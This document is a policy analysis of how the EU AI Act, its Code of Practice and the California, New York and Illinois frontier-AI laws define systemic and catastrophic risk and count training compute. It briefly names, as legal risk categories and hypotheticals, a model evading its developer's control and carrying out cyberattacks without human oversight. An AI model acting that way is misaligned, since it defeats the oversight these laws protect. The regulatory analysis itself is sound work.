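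A list also identifies where a platform should look without specifying how serious or widespread a problem must be to count as systemic. Critics cited in the paper fear that, without a core definition, the term's meaning will depend on political pressure and negotiation with the platforms. They also ask which "system" a platform must assess, since it could be a single recommendation algorithm, the advertising software or the whole service.

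The two laws also address different kinds of spread, with the DSA focusing on content that passes between users and the AI Act on problems that pass from a model into the products built on it. Both happen when a platform has its own AI model. X's chatbot Grok, for example, produced sexual images of people without their consent, and X distributed them at scale. Recital 118 of the AI Act covers models built into very large platforms or search engines. It presumes that a provider that complies with the DSA has met the AI Act's corresponding duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues argue that this presumption can work only if platforms assess the model and the distribution of its output together.

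### The Code of Practice's compromise

The drafters of the Code of Practice had to turn Article 3(65) into a procedure that a company could follow. Hacker and colleagues report considerable tension in the negotiations over whether to focus on extreme dangers to society or give equal weight to risks such as discrimination, which may already be affecting people but whose harms are harder for providers to predict.

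The result has two parts. Every signatory must assess four "specified systemic risks", whatever it thinks of its own model. Samwald and colleagues describe them as follows:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons significantly easier to obtain.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
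- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

The Code treats these four risks as systemic from the start, so the arguments about specificity and the Union market are largely irrelevant to them.

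Every other risk goes through a general identification step. The signatory lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives many examples, including non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment, economic security and the concentration of power. The signatory then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic.

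The Code treats the elements of Article 3(65) as "essential" characteristics of systemic risk. It adds six "contributing" characteristics, such as how fast the harm could develop and whether anyone could reverse it. Another is whether the risk could trigger other risks or a chain reaction, which is close to the core of systemic risk in finance but is not essential in the Code.

The Code therefore covers fundamental rights, but gives them a weaker position than the four risks that providers must always assess. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also distinguishes these four from the other risks that providers are expected to identify. A company could look for those other risks in good faith and conclude that discrimination is no worse in its newest model than in older ones. The Code would then not require it to analyse discrimination further.

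Other researchers had read the Act differently before the Code was finished. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) gave its participants four categories taken from the Act: disruption of critical sectors, negative effects on democratic processes, risks to public health and safety including weapons, and harmful bias and discrimination. The Code's main categories include loss of control, which is not among these four, and leave out bias. Recital 110 of the Act mentions both, so the Act did not require the Code's drafters to make that choice.

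The Commission's page on the *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes systemic risks even more narrowly, as "risks from the most advanced models". This shorthand leaves out the market impact and the spread through the value chain.

### Catastrophic risk in the state laws

California's SB 53 uses numbers instead. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. "Work" here means developing, storing, using or deploying the model. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

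- It provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk must meet one of the size conditions and also arise through one of these routes. A model that evades its developer's control does not pose a catastrophic risk unless this could foreseeably lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary presents the size conditions and the routes as alternatives, which would make the definition much wider than it is.

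The definition also has three exclusions. The first covers risks from information that the public can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government, and the third covers harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A separate section excludes any fall in the value of equity, so a stock market crash does not by itself add to the total. Property can be "tangible or intangible", which probably includes stolen money or destroyed data, but the statute does not settle whether lost business income counts.

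New York and Illinois have adopted the same approach as California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York and California now use the same definition of catastrophic risk, and the wording of the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) is nearly identical to California's. Davis Wright Tremaine confirms that the law Illinois enacted has the same exclusions.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk more broadly in its protections for employees who report dangers, where the risk can come from any foundation model, not only a frontier model. A safety employee at a frontier developer could therefore be legally protected for reporting a danger from a smaller model, even though the company would have no duty to report an incident involving that model.

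These definitions changed considerably as the bills developed. An early version of the vetoed SB 1047 used the term "hazardous capability". According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, the harms it covered included mass casualties from weapons and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The harm had to be "significantly more difficult" to cause without the model, so a developer would have had to compare its model with the other means available to an attacker.

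A later version replaced this with "critical harm", which the legal blog Inside Global Tech describes as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage that a model caused or materially enabled. The definition listed harm from weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and unsupervised acts by a model that would be crimes if a human committed them. It also included other grave harms of comparable severity.

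SB 53 doubled the damage threshold and dropped the general category. It also changed the rule on cyberattacks. Under the later version of SB 1047, a model could meet the definition by conducting an attack or by giving instructions for one. Under SB 53's cyberattack provision, the model has to act without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal gang closely directed the model at every stage would seem to fall outside that provision, however much damage it caused.

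Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53, the law that followed. That is true overall, but SB 53 defines catastrophic risk more widely in some ways. Cyberattacks no longer have to hit critical infrastructure, serious injuries count as well as deaths, and a model evading human control is a separate category. SB 53's figure of 50 people is also much clearer than SB 1047's "mass casualties".

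New York's definition became wider too. Its first version set a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum adds that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The final law requires only a foreseeable and material risk, which can exist even when the harm is unlikely.

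### Four cases under both definitions

The table shows how these laws would probably treat four hypothetical cases. In each case, a large developer trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations and sells access to it in the EU and all three states.

| Case | Systemic risk in the EU | Catastrophic risk in the states |
|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring across thousands of firms | Arguable | No |
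| A cyberattack that causes $800 million in damage | Yes, as a specified risk | Not at this level of damage |
| Help with a pathogen that kills 60 people | Yes, as a specified risk | Yes, if the help was expert-level and not publicly available |
| Simultaneous failure of many banks' AI agents | Arguable | Almost certainly not |

**Biased hiring.** Software companies build the model into tools that rank job applicants. Thousands of employers use these tools, which consistently rank older candidates too low. The state definition does not cover this because nobody dies, lost job opportunities are hardly damage to property, and the model does none of the things the definition lists. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most other state AI laws and proposals focus on bias, discrimination or consumer matters, so an applicant may have a remedy under another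 law.

In the EU, mass discrimination affects fundamental rights and has clearly spread through the value chain. Hacker and colleagues also find an economic effect, because biased tools prevent employers from matching the best workers to jobs. It is harder to show that the risk is specific to the capabilities of advanced models. In the research they review, some training methods reduce explicit bias in larger models, but implicit bias seems to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. They conclude that mass discrimination is a systemic risk, partly because people use advanced models more widely and trust them more. This conclusion is reasonable but relies heavily on reach, and a provider that measured no more bias in its new model than in its old one could reasonably disagree.

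In the cyberattack example, the model breaks into a logistics company's network without human supervision and destroys data and equipment worth $800 million. The state laws list this kind of attack as a way catastrophic risk can arise, but the damage is $200 million short of their $1 billion threshold. It would have exceeded the $500 million threshold in SB 1047 if the network counted as critical infrastructure. Under the state laws, the developer still had a catastrophic risk to assess if, before the attack, it could foresee a material risk of one causing more than $1 billion in damage.

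The EU sets no damage figure for systemic risk. Signatories to the Code must assess cyber offence however much damage is expected, because the Code lists it as a specified risk. This duty applies whether the model acts alone or a human attacker directs it, since the Code covers help that makes sophisticated attacks significantly easier.

Suppose a small group uses the model to create a virus as a weapon and releases it, killing 60 people. The casualties exceed the states' threshold of 50, although 60 deaths alone would not have reached New York's original threshold of 100. The developer's best defence would be that the information was already public from a source other than a foundation model, so finding the same answer in a rival's chatbot would not help. It is unclear how this exclusion would apply if every fact was in a published paper but only the model had assembled them into workable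 instructions.

Article 3(65) fits this case awkwardly. An outbreak that kills 60 people may not have a significant impact on the Union market, and access to the model's knowledge, not the disease, spreads along the value chain. The Code avoids this problem by specifying biological risk. It also covers accidents, so it would apply if the virus had escaped from a careless research laboratory. The weapons provisions in the states' laws might not apply, because nobody would have been making a weapon.

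The result could have been different if the group had used a specialised biological model. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) finds the AI Act ambiguous about whether one such model is general-purpose. If it is not, the rules on systemic risk do not apply, even though recital 110 mentions weapons development. The paper argues that tying those rules to models of human language obstructs their purpose. In the states, such a model would also have to meet the definition of a foundation model and pass 10^26 operations.

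In a hypothetical case, dozens of banks use agents built on the same model to manage their cash and investments. One morning, the agents all misread the same market data and sell the same bonds. Prices fall, other institutions lose money, and several banks run short of cash. This would count as systemic risk under either Kaufman and Scott's definition or Schwarcz's.

The state definition would almost certainly not cover it, even if the losses reached $100 billion. Some of the losses might count as lost property, though any fall in the banks' share prices would not. But the agents did not help to make a weapon, attack a computer network or evade anyone's control, and an honest trading error is not theft.

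The EU definition fits better. The market impact is obvious, the failure spread from one model through many products, and the Code's examples include economic security and critical sectors. Whether the risk meets the specificity requirement is again doubtful, because the banks' shared dependence on one model caused the failure, and an older model could have made the same mistake. The provider might still have to treat the risk as systemic if banks trusted only the most capable models with such work. Since this is not one of the Code's four specified risks, the provider would have to identify it in the general risk identification step, probably without knowing how many banks relied on its model or what they had asked their agents to do.

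## How training compute is counted

Companies have to look for these risks only if the law covers their models, which in both the EU and the states depends largely on training compute. No instrument measures training compute directly, so companies have to estimate it, often before training starts. They also have to decide which computations count as training.

Among these laws, only the EU's comes with a detailed method for counting training compute. The method is in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), document C(2025) 5045 final. The state laws set a compute threshold but give no method for calculating a model's training compute.

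### Counting from the model's design

A company that knows the size of its model and the amount of training data can estimate the compute from those two figures. For an ordinary language model, the Commission gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. A token is a short piece of text, usually a word or part of one.

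The 6 comes from the two steps of training. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a multiplication and an addition). In the backward pass, software works out how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more. A trained model needs only the forward pass to write text, so it uses about two operations per parameter per token.

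D includes a token every time the model processes it. One of the eight models in the annex had 61 billion tokens of training data, but its developer ran the model through them 164 times, so the Commission sets D at about 10 trillion.

The approximation is for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Suppose such a model has a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them on each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters gives 9 × 10^25 operations, above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but counting only the active ones gives about 2.9 × 10^24, which is below it. The second figure is the better estimate, because the Commission's general rule is to multiply the number of passes by the operations performed in each.

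Long documents cause a smaller problem. A language model compares each token with the others in its context, the text it takes in at once, and the formula doesn't count this work. *Scaling laws for neural language models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), which the Commission cites for the formula, treats the omission as minor if the context is short compared with twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). For a model with a width of 8,192, a context of 8,192 tokens adds about 8% to the total. A context of 131,072 tokens more than doubles it, although developers often use such long contexts only late in training. The Commission's footnote compares the context with the number of parameters instead of the width. This looks like a mistake, since practically every modern language model would pass that test.

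### Counting from the hardware

The other method starts from the chips:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve on average. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. If the number of chips changes during training, the company calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results. If the company mixes types of chip, it uses a weighted average of their peak speeds.

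The Commission applies this method to a language model whose developer reported 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. It uses the chip's peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and assumes 50% utilisation, which gives about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

The estimated total depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. If the chips had achieved 35%, the true total would have been 30% lower. A company can measure utilisation during its own training run, but before the run it must estimate it from similar runs.

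Peak speed also depends on numerical precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Chips typically perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so a company cannot count an 8-bit operation as half an operation, and it must use the peak speed for the format it trained in. The AI Act refers only to floating-point operations, while the state laws also count integer operations. A developer that used integer arithmetic for part of its training would still have to count that part in California, but might argue that it does not count toward the EU threshold.

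Providers may use either method, or different methods for different parts of the work. The design method suits a planned pre-training run, where the company has already decided on P and D. The hardware method is probably easier for reinforcement learning, where several models may run at once and attempts vary in length.

### What goes into the total

The guidelines use "training compute" in two senses. For ordinary general-purpose models, it covers only computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters. A company compares this figure with 10^23 operations, the level that suggests a model is general-purpose. For the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, the company must calculate a cumulative total that also includes some of the computation used to prepare for those updates.

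The idea of counting compute cumulatively comes from recital 111 of the AI Act, which mentions pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by a model). The Commission considered it impossible to list everything that counts because methods change so fast. Its general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and it gives examples of compute that does and does not count.

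| Activity | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other work that directly updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the provider merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
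| Evaluations and adversarial testing | No |
| Research and failed experiments that help only through what people learn from them | No |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The rule on discarded samples can greatly change the compute total. If a model writes 100 answers and the provider trains on the best 10, the provider counts the computation behind all 100, because it needed them all to find those 10. But if an experiment in generating data fails and the provider discards all the results, none of the computation counts. The guidelines do not settle intermediate cases, such as when a provider abandons a project to generate data but keeps a few hundred useful samples.

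In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task. These attempts are much like private synthetic data, so the provider should presumably count the computation used to generate all of them, including the unsuccessful ones. The computation for a reward model, which scores the attempts, is harder to classify. The Commission excludes the computation used to train the reward model but does not mention the computation used to run it. Running it probably counts under the general rule, since the scores help to improve the main model.

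The last exclusion mostly affects companies that use the hardware method. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight, so a company that counts every operation its chips perform could overstate its total by a third.

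### A model close to the threshold

Suppose a company trains a dense language model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The design method gives:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is comfortably below 10^25. But 5 trillion of those tokens are synthetic, and the company generated them privately with an existing model of 400 billion parameters. Generation needs only the forward pass, so it adds:

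2 × (400 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is 1.03 × 10^25, just above the AI Act's threshold, so the model is now presumed to have high-impact capabilities, although neither its size nor its training run has changed.

The calculation assumes that the company kept everything it generated. If it had generated 20 trillion tokens and kept the best quarter, the generation alone would have taken 1.6 × 10^25 operations. If it had instead trained on a public synthetic data set of the same size, it would not have had to count the generation, and the total would have stayed at 6.3 × 10^24. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. That reason hardly applies to a company that publishes data it generated itself, but the wording of the exclusion seems to cover this case too.

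Providers may use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. If the estimate is 1.03 × 10^25, the true total could be anywhere from about 7.2 × 10^24 to 1.34 × 10^25, so it could be on either side of the 10^25 threshold. The same is true for any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25.

The company still has to notify the Commission, because the guidelines base the duty on the estimate. The 30% margin allows for honest error, so the company cannot subtract it to get below the threshold. It must also document its assumptions and the uncertainty. The Commission asks for the estimate to two significant figures, so this company would report 1.0 × 10^25, which makes the model look as if it only met the threshold.

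A provider whose estimate is slightly below the threshold, such as 9 × 10^24, should keep monitoring its actual and expected compute. It may have to notify early if it can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to cross the threshold.

### Further training by the same provider

A model's training compute total can rise after release because the provider's later development of the model is part of the same "lifecycle". The lifecycle does not include smaller experimental runs before the large pre-training run.

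A provider cannot restart the count by giving a new version a new name. If it releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and uses another 2.5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning a year later, the total becomes 1.05 × 10^25 and the provider has to notify. If it starts a new pre-training run from the old weights, it has to include the operations used to train them.

Recital 111 describes the cumulative total as covering methods meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", so a provider could argue that training after release does not count. The Commission has in effect rejected this argument by telling providers to monitor compute throughout the lifecycle. This is sensible, since otherwise a company could release a model early and do much of the training afterwards. However, only the Court of Justice can confirm the Commission's reading.

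### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

The Commission considers a company that modifies another company's model to be a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. Many companies fine-tune models on their own documents, and the Commission did not want each of them to take on a provider's duties.

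The threshold is relative because fine-tuning a large model takes more computation than fine-tuning a small one on the same data, so a fixed number would have treated identical projects differently depending on the model's size. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training compute and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

The modifier may not know how much compute the original took. If it cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines provide a fallback:

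- If the original model has systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.
- For any other general-purpose model, the limit is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

Suppose a company spends 3.5 × 10^24 operations fine-tuning a model with systemic risk that originally took 2 × 10^25 to train. The limit is a third of the original figure, or about 6.7 × 10^24, so the company does not become a provider. This holds even if both estimates are wrong by 30% in the least favourable directions. But if the company can neither know nor estimate the original figure, the limit falls to 3.3 × 10^24 and the same fine-tuning makes it a provider.

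The Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the company must notify the Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk. The company's technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only the modification.

The fallback gives modifiers a strong reason to ask for the original figure, but they may not get it. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, providers must describe their computational resources in the documentation they keep for authorities. The documentation for companies that build on the model covers items such as its architecture and parameters, but the Commission does not list compute among them. A modifier that knows the number of parameters could guess the number of training tokens and use the 6 · P · D formula. The guidelines do not specify how good that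 guess must be to replace the fallback.

For most models with systemic risk, the fallback is the stricter test, because training them took more than 10^25 operations. It is the looser test for a model that the Commission has designated despite a lower total. If training such a model took 3 × 10^24 operations, the ordinary limit would be 10^24, but a modifier that did not know the training total could use more than three times that amount before reaching the fallback.

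A more basic weakness is that changes that use little compute can matter. A company might remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original compute and make the model considerably more dangerous. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still find a significant change in systemic risk, but the company would have had little warning.

Compute is also hard to count for merged models. Suppose a company averages the weights of two open models that each took 6 × 10^24 operations to train. The averaging takes almost no compute, but the provider of a merged model must count the training behind all the weights. If the two training runs were separate, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. However, it is unclear whether the company is a provider at all, because the guidelines do not specify whether the second model's training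 compute counts as part of the modification.

### Fine-tuning under the state laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds the compute used in later training to the original total, but refers only to changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* uses the same words.

For a developer that improves its own model, this works much like the EU's lifecycle counting. A model initially trained with 9 × 10^25 operations becomes a frontier model once its developer has used more than another 10^25 to improve it.

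The rules are less clear when a different company does the extra training. Suppose a startup takes an open model that required 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25. In the EU, the startup would fall below the one-third limit because it added only 22% of the original compute. In California, the combined total of 1.1 × 10^26 appears to make the result a frontier model. But the statute defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the startup has used only a fifth of the threshold amount.

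The narrower reading, under which the startup counts only its own compute, is probably right. If the original run also counted, a small firm that fine-tuned a frontier model for an afternoon would become a frontier developer, which would be hard to reconcile with the legislature's aim of sparing smaller companies. However, the narrower reading can leave a frontier model without a frontier developer, because the original company stopped below the threshold and the startup never used enough compute of its own to reach it.

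According to a California State Assembly analysis, a version of the state's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a model fine-tuned from a covered model if the fine-tuning itself exceeded a compute threshold. From 2027, a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have set that threshold. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning.

The state laws also leave out most of the detail in the Commission's annex, including any mention of synthetic data, discarded samples or a margin of error. If the 70-billion-parameter example used ten times as much compute, with 6.3 × 10^25 operations for training and 4 × 10^25 for data generation, it would exceed 10^26 only if data generation counted. The statutes list what the total "shall include", but the list is not exhaustive, so a developer could defend either counting data generation or leaving it out.

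### Distilled models

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the parent. The student is usually much smaller and cheaper to run, but it can acquire much of the parent's ability.

In the EU, the provider of a student model does not have to count the compute used to train the parent model. Suppose a parent with 400 billion parameters took 7.2 × 10^25 operations to train and then generates a trillion tokens for a student with 30 billion parameters, which trains on 10 trillion tokens in all. Training the student takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations. Generating the parent's outputs adds 8 × 10^23 if they are not public, for a total of 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the EU threshold.

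If another company owns the parent model, the student's provider may have trouble with even this calculation. The rule on private synthetic data makes no exception for outputs generated on another company's servers, so the provider would have to estimate the parent's size, which its owner may keep secret.

When a provider distils its own model, the lifecycle rule may matter more than the compute total. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to separate one model from the next, so a small student of a model with systemic risk could inherit the parent's status. However, the parent's training is excluded from the student's total, and there would be little reason for that if the two were always one model. A provider could use this to argue that its student is a separate model, but could not rely on the argument succeeding.

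New York's first RAISE Act was much stricter. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and also models produced from them by "knowledge distillation". A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. The smaller model could therefore be a frontier model even if its own training used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

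The amended law dropped both the distillation clause and the cost condition, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The legislature replaced the whole first text with one based on California's law, which has never had a rule on distillation. Davis Wright Tremaine describes that alignment as the answer to Governor Hochul's complaint about specificity. The clause therefore seems to have disappeared because the legislature was matching California's law, not because it specifically decided that distilled models were harmless.

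The complaint about specificity fits the clause fairly well. A developer would have had to decide when a student model's capabilities were "similar" to its parent's, and perhaps whether training on web pages that contained some chatbot output counted as distillation. But the clause addressed a real gap. Under the final law, a distilled model is a frontier model only if its own training compute exceeds 10^26 operations.

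### Checking a reported figure

The Commission is best placed to check a compute figure because a provider that notifies it must include the estimate and describe the method used, including any approximations. The Commission can also request the technical documentation, which covers the model's architecture, training process, computational resources and energy consumption. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

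An official with these documents could start by comparing the two formulas. The design method gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations for the 70-billion-parameter model above. At half their peak speed, 10,000 H100 chips would take just under 15 days to perform them, or about 3.5 million chip-hours. At roughly 700 watts per chip, that is about 2.5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, before cooling and other equipment. If cloud bills or electricity records showed five times as much usage, the company would have to explain what the rest was for.

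An official cannot tell from records of chip use alone whether a company has underreported its training compute. Suppose a company runs 20,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 40% of peak speed. The chips perform about 6 × 10^25 operations, but the company reports only 8 × 10^24 as training and attributes the rest to failed experiments, evaluations and serving customers, all of which are legitimate exclusions. To test the claim, the official would need the logs of individual jobs and enough technical knowledge to tell an abandoned experiment from a stage of training.

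Access to the model is of limited help in checking its training compute. The weights show the number of parameters but not how many tokens the developer used, how much synthetic data it discarded or how long reinforcement learning lasted. The Commission may also have too few people to do these checks. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), and checking compute is only one of many tasks they could be given.

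Outsiders can roughly estimate training compute when a developer publishes enough information. The Commission did this for the eight models in its annex, using details such as parameter counts, token counts and chip-hours. When a developer publishes none of these, outsiders have to estimate several inputs, and the errors in those estimates multiply.

The providers whose compute totals most need checking may never report them. A provider that puts its total at 9 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to notify the Commission. If its model also qualifies for the open-source exemption, the provider does not have to keep technical documentation for authorities, although the weights and architecture are public. The Commission can designate the model and fine the provider if it discovers that the provider should have notified it, but it first needs a reason to investigate.

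State officials receive less information about compute. SB 53 does not require developers to disclose it, and its mandatory transparency report covers matters such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. New York will require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement listing their owners, addresses and contacts. The law lets the supervising office ask for other information in that statement, so it could probably add a compute figure. Even then, only companies that already accept that they are large frontier developers would be likely to file the statement.

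President Biden's order would have given the federal government a partial check on compute counts, because it required reports on large computing clusters as well as on models. The state laws have no equivalent, so an employee may be the person most likely to reveal an undercount. SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who tell the attorney general or a federal authority that their company has violated the law. New York's legislature removed whistleblower protections from its bill before the law was final, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

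## Where the compute line is drawn and how well it tracks risk

A company uses the counting rules to total the compute for its model. Whether that total triggers any duties depends on the threshold, and lawmakers have chosen thresholds that differ by a factor of a thousand.

| Threshold | Where it appears | Status in December 2026 | Models it was meant to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Models larger than any on the market in 2023 |
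| 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Specialised models that might help someone make a biological weapon |
| 10^25 | AI Act, Article 51 | In force | Models as capable as the most advanced ones |
| 10^23 | The Commission's guidelines | In use | General-purpose models of any kind |
| 10^26 | Laws of California, New York and Illinois | In force in California; from 1 January 2027 in the others | Models that might pose catastrophic risks |

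A training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million if renting an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2 an hour. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so the run would take roughly 69 million chip-hours. At the same price, 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million and 10^23 about $140,000, which many university laboratories could afford.

### Where the numbers came from

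The Biden administration introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023, when no model on the market had reached it, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. That December, the EU's negotiators settled on 10^25, close to the level of the best models of the time. The first model to reach 10^25 in Epoch AI's count was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining frontier model*. California later adopted the 10^26 threshold, and New York and Illinois followed California.

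South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also attaches safety duties to cumulative training compute. The Act leaves the threshold to a decree, and the government's September 2025 draft put it at 10^26. Britain has no statutory threshold, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes the country's emerging code of practice for frontier AI as using comparable levels.

The Center for Data Innovation argues that these definitions have no strong technical basis. The criticism is fair in that nobody has shown that danger jumps at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Lawmakers chose both round numbers based on the size of the leading models in 2023.

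### How many models exceed each threshold

Most published figures go back to Epoch AI, which estimates training compute from the information developers make public.

| Threshold | Models at or above it | Date | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | At least 201, and possibly 126 more | July 2025 | Count based on estimates |
| 10^25 | 33, from 12 developers | June 2025 | Count of publicly disclosed models |
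| 10^26 | The first, xAI's Grok 3 | February 2025 | Estimate for one model |
| 10^26 | About 30 | By 2027 | Projection for "notable" models |
| 10^26 | More than 200 | By 2030 | Projection for "notable" models |

The count of 33 is well out of date. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months. Rijo wrote in October 2026 only that "far fewer" models exceed 10^26. Two well-known developers outside the United States and China, Mistral AI of France and Cohere of Canada, were still below it on 30 July 2026, according to the third-party estimates that Schwab and colleagues used.

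If the projections are right, the number of models above 10^26 will almost double every year between 2027 and 2030. The number of regulated companies will probably grow more slowly, because one developer often trains several large models. The Center for Data Innovation still sees a problem because a threshold meant for a handful of systems would cover a couple of hundred.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

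A company knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, because it has to buy or rent the chips. This is the main practical advantage of compute over capability tests, which can't be run until there is a model to test.

A company cannot easily hide a run of 10^26 operations completely, because it would have to conceal tens of thousands of chips and the electricity they use. But it can attribute much of its compute to failed experiments or to serving customers, so Rijo's description of compute as "easy to count and hard to fake" is too generous.

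Compute is also hard to do without. Researchers measure the result of pre-training by its loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Over a wide range, loss falls with training compute roughly as follows:

L = L₀ + A · C^(−α)

A model's loss falls as compute increases, but no amount of compute can get it below a certain floor. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the remaining distance to that floor. Researchers fit this curve to data, and developers can therefore predict quite well what a larger run will achieve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

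*Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* gives some reason to doubt that a small company can make up for a lack of compute with better algorithms. In the experiments it summarises, most innovations helped small and large training runs about equally, but together they made training less than ten times as efficient. Most of the past decade's gains in pre-training efficiency came from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. A developer with few chips gets much less from these, so lack of compute remains a real obstacle.

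### What better algorithms do to a fixed number

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that software progress usually means that better software lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of k, a model that used to need C operations needs only C/k.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure k. They took a published model recipe and a public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models using different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, k is about 44 over six years, or about 1.9 a year. At that rate, a level of capability that needed 10^26 operations in late 2023 would need only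 about 1.5 × 10^25 in late 2026, which would put a new model at that level well outside California's law.

This illustration is rough because Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than California's threshold, and their benchmark scores were noisy. The true figure at the frontier could be higher if the most important innovations help large runs more than small ones. Leading developers also keep many of their methods secret.

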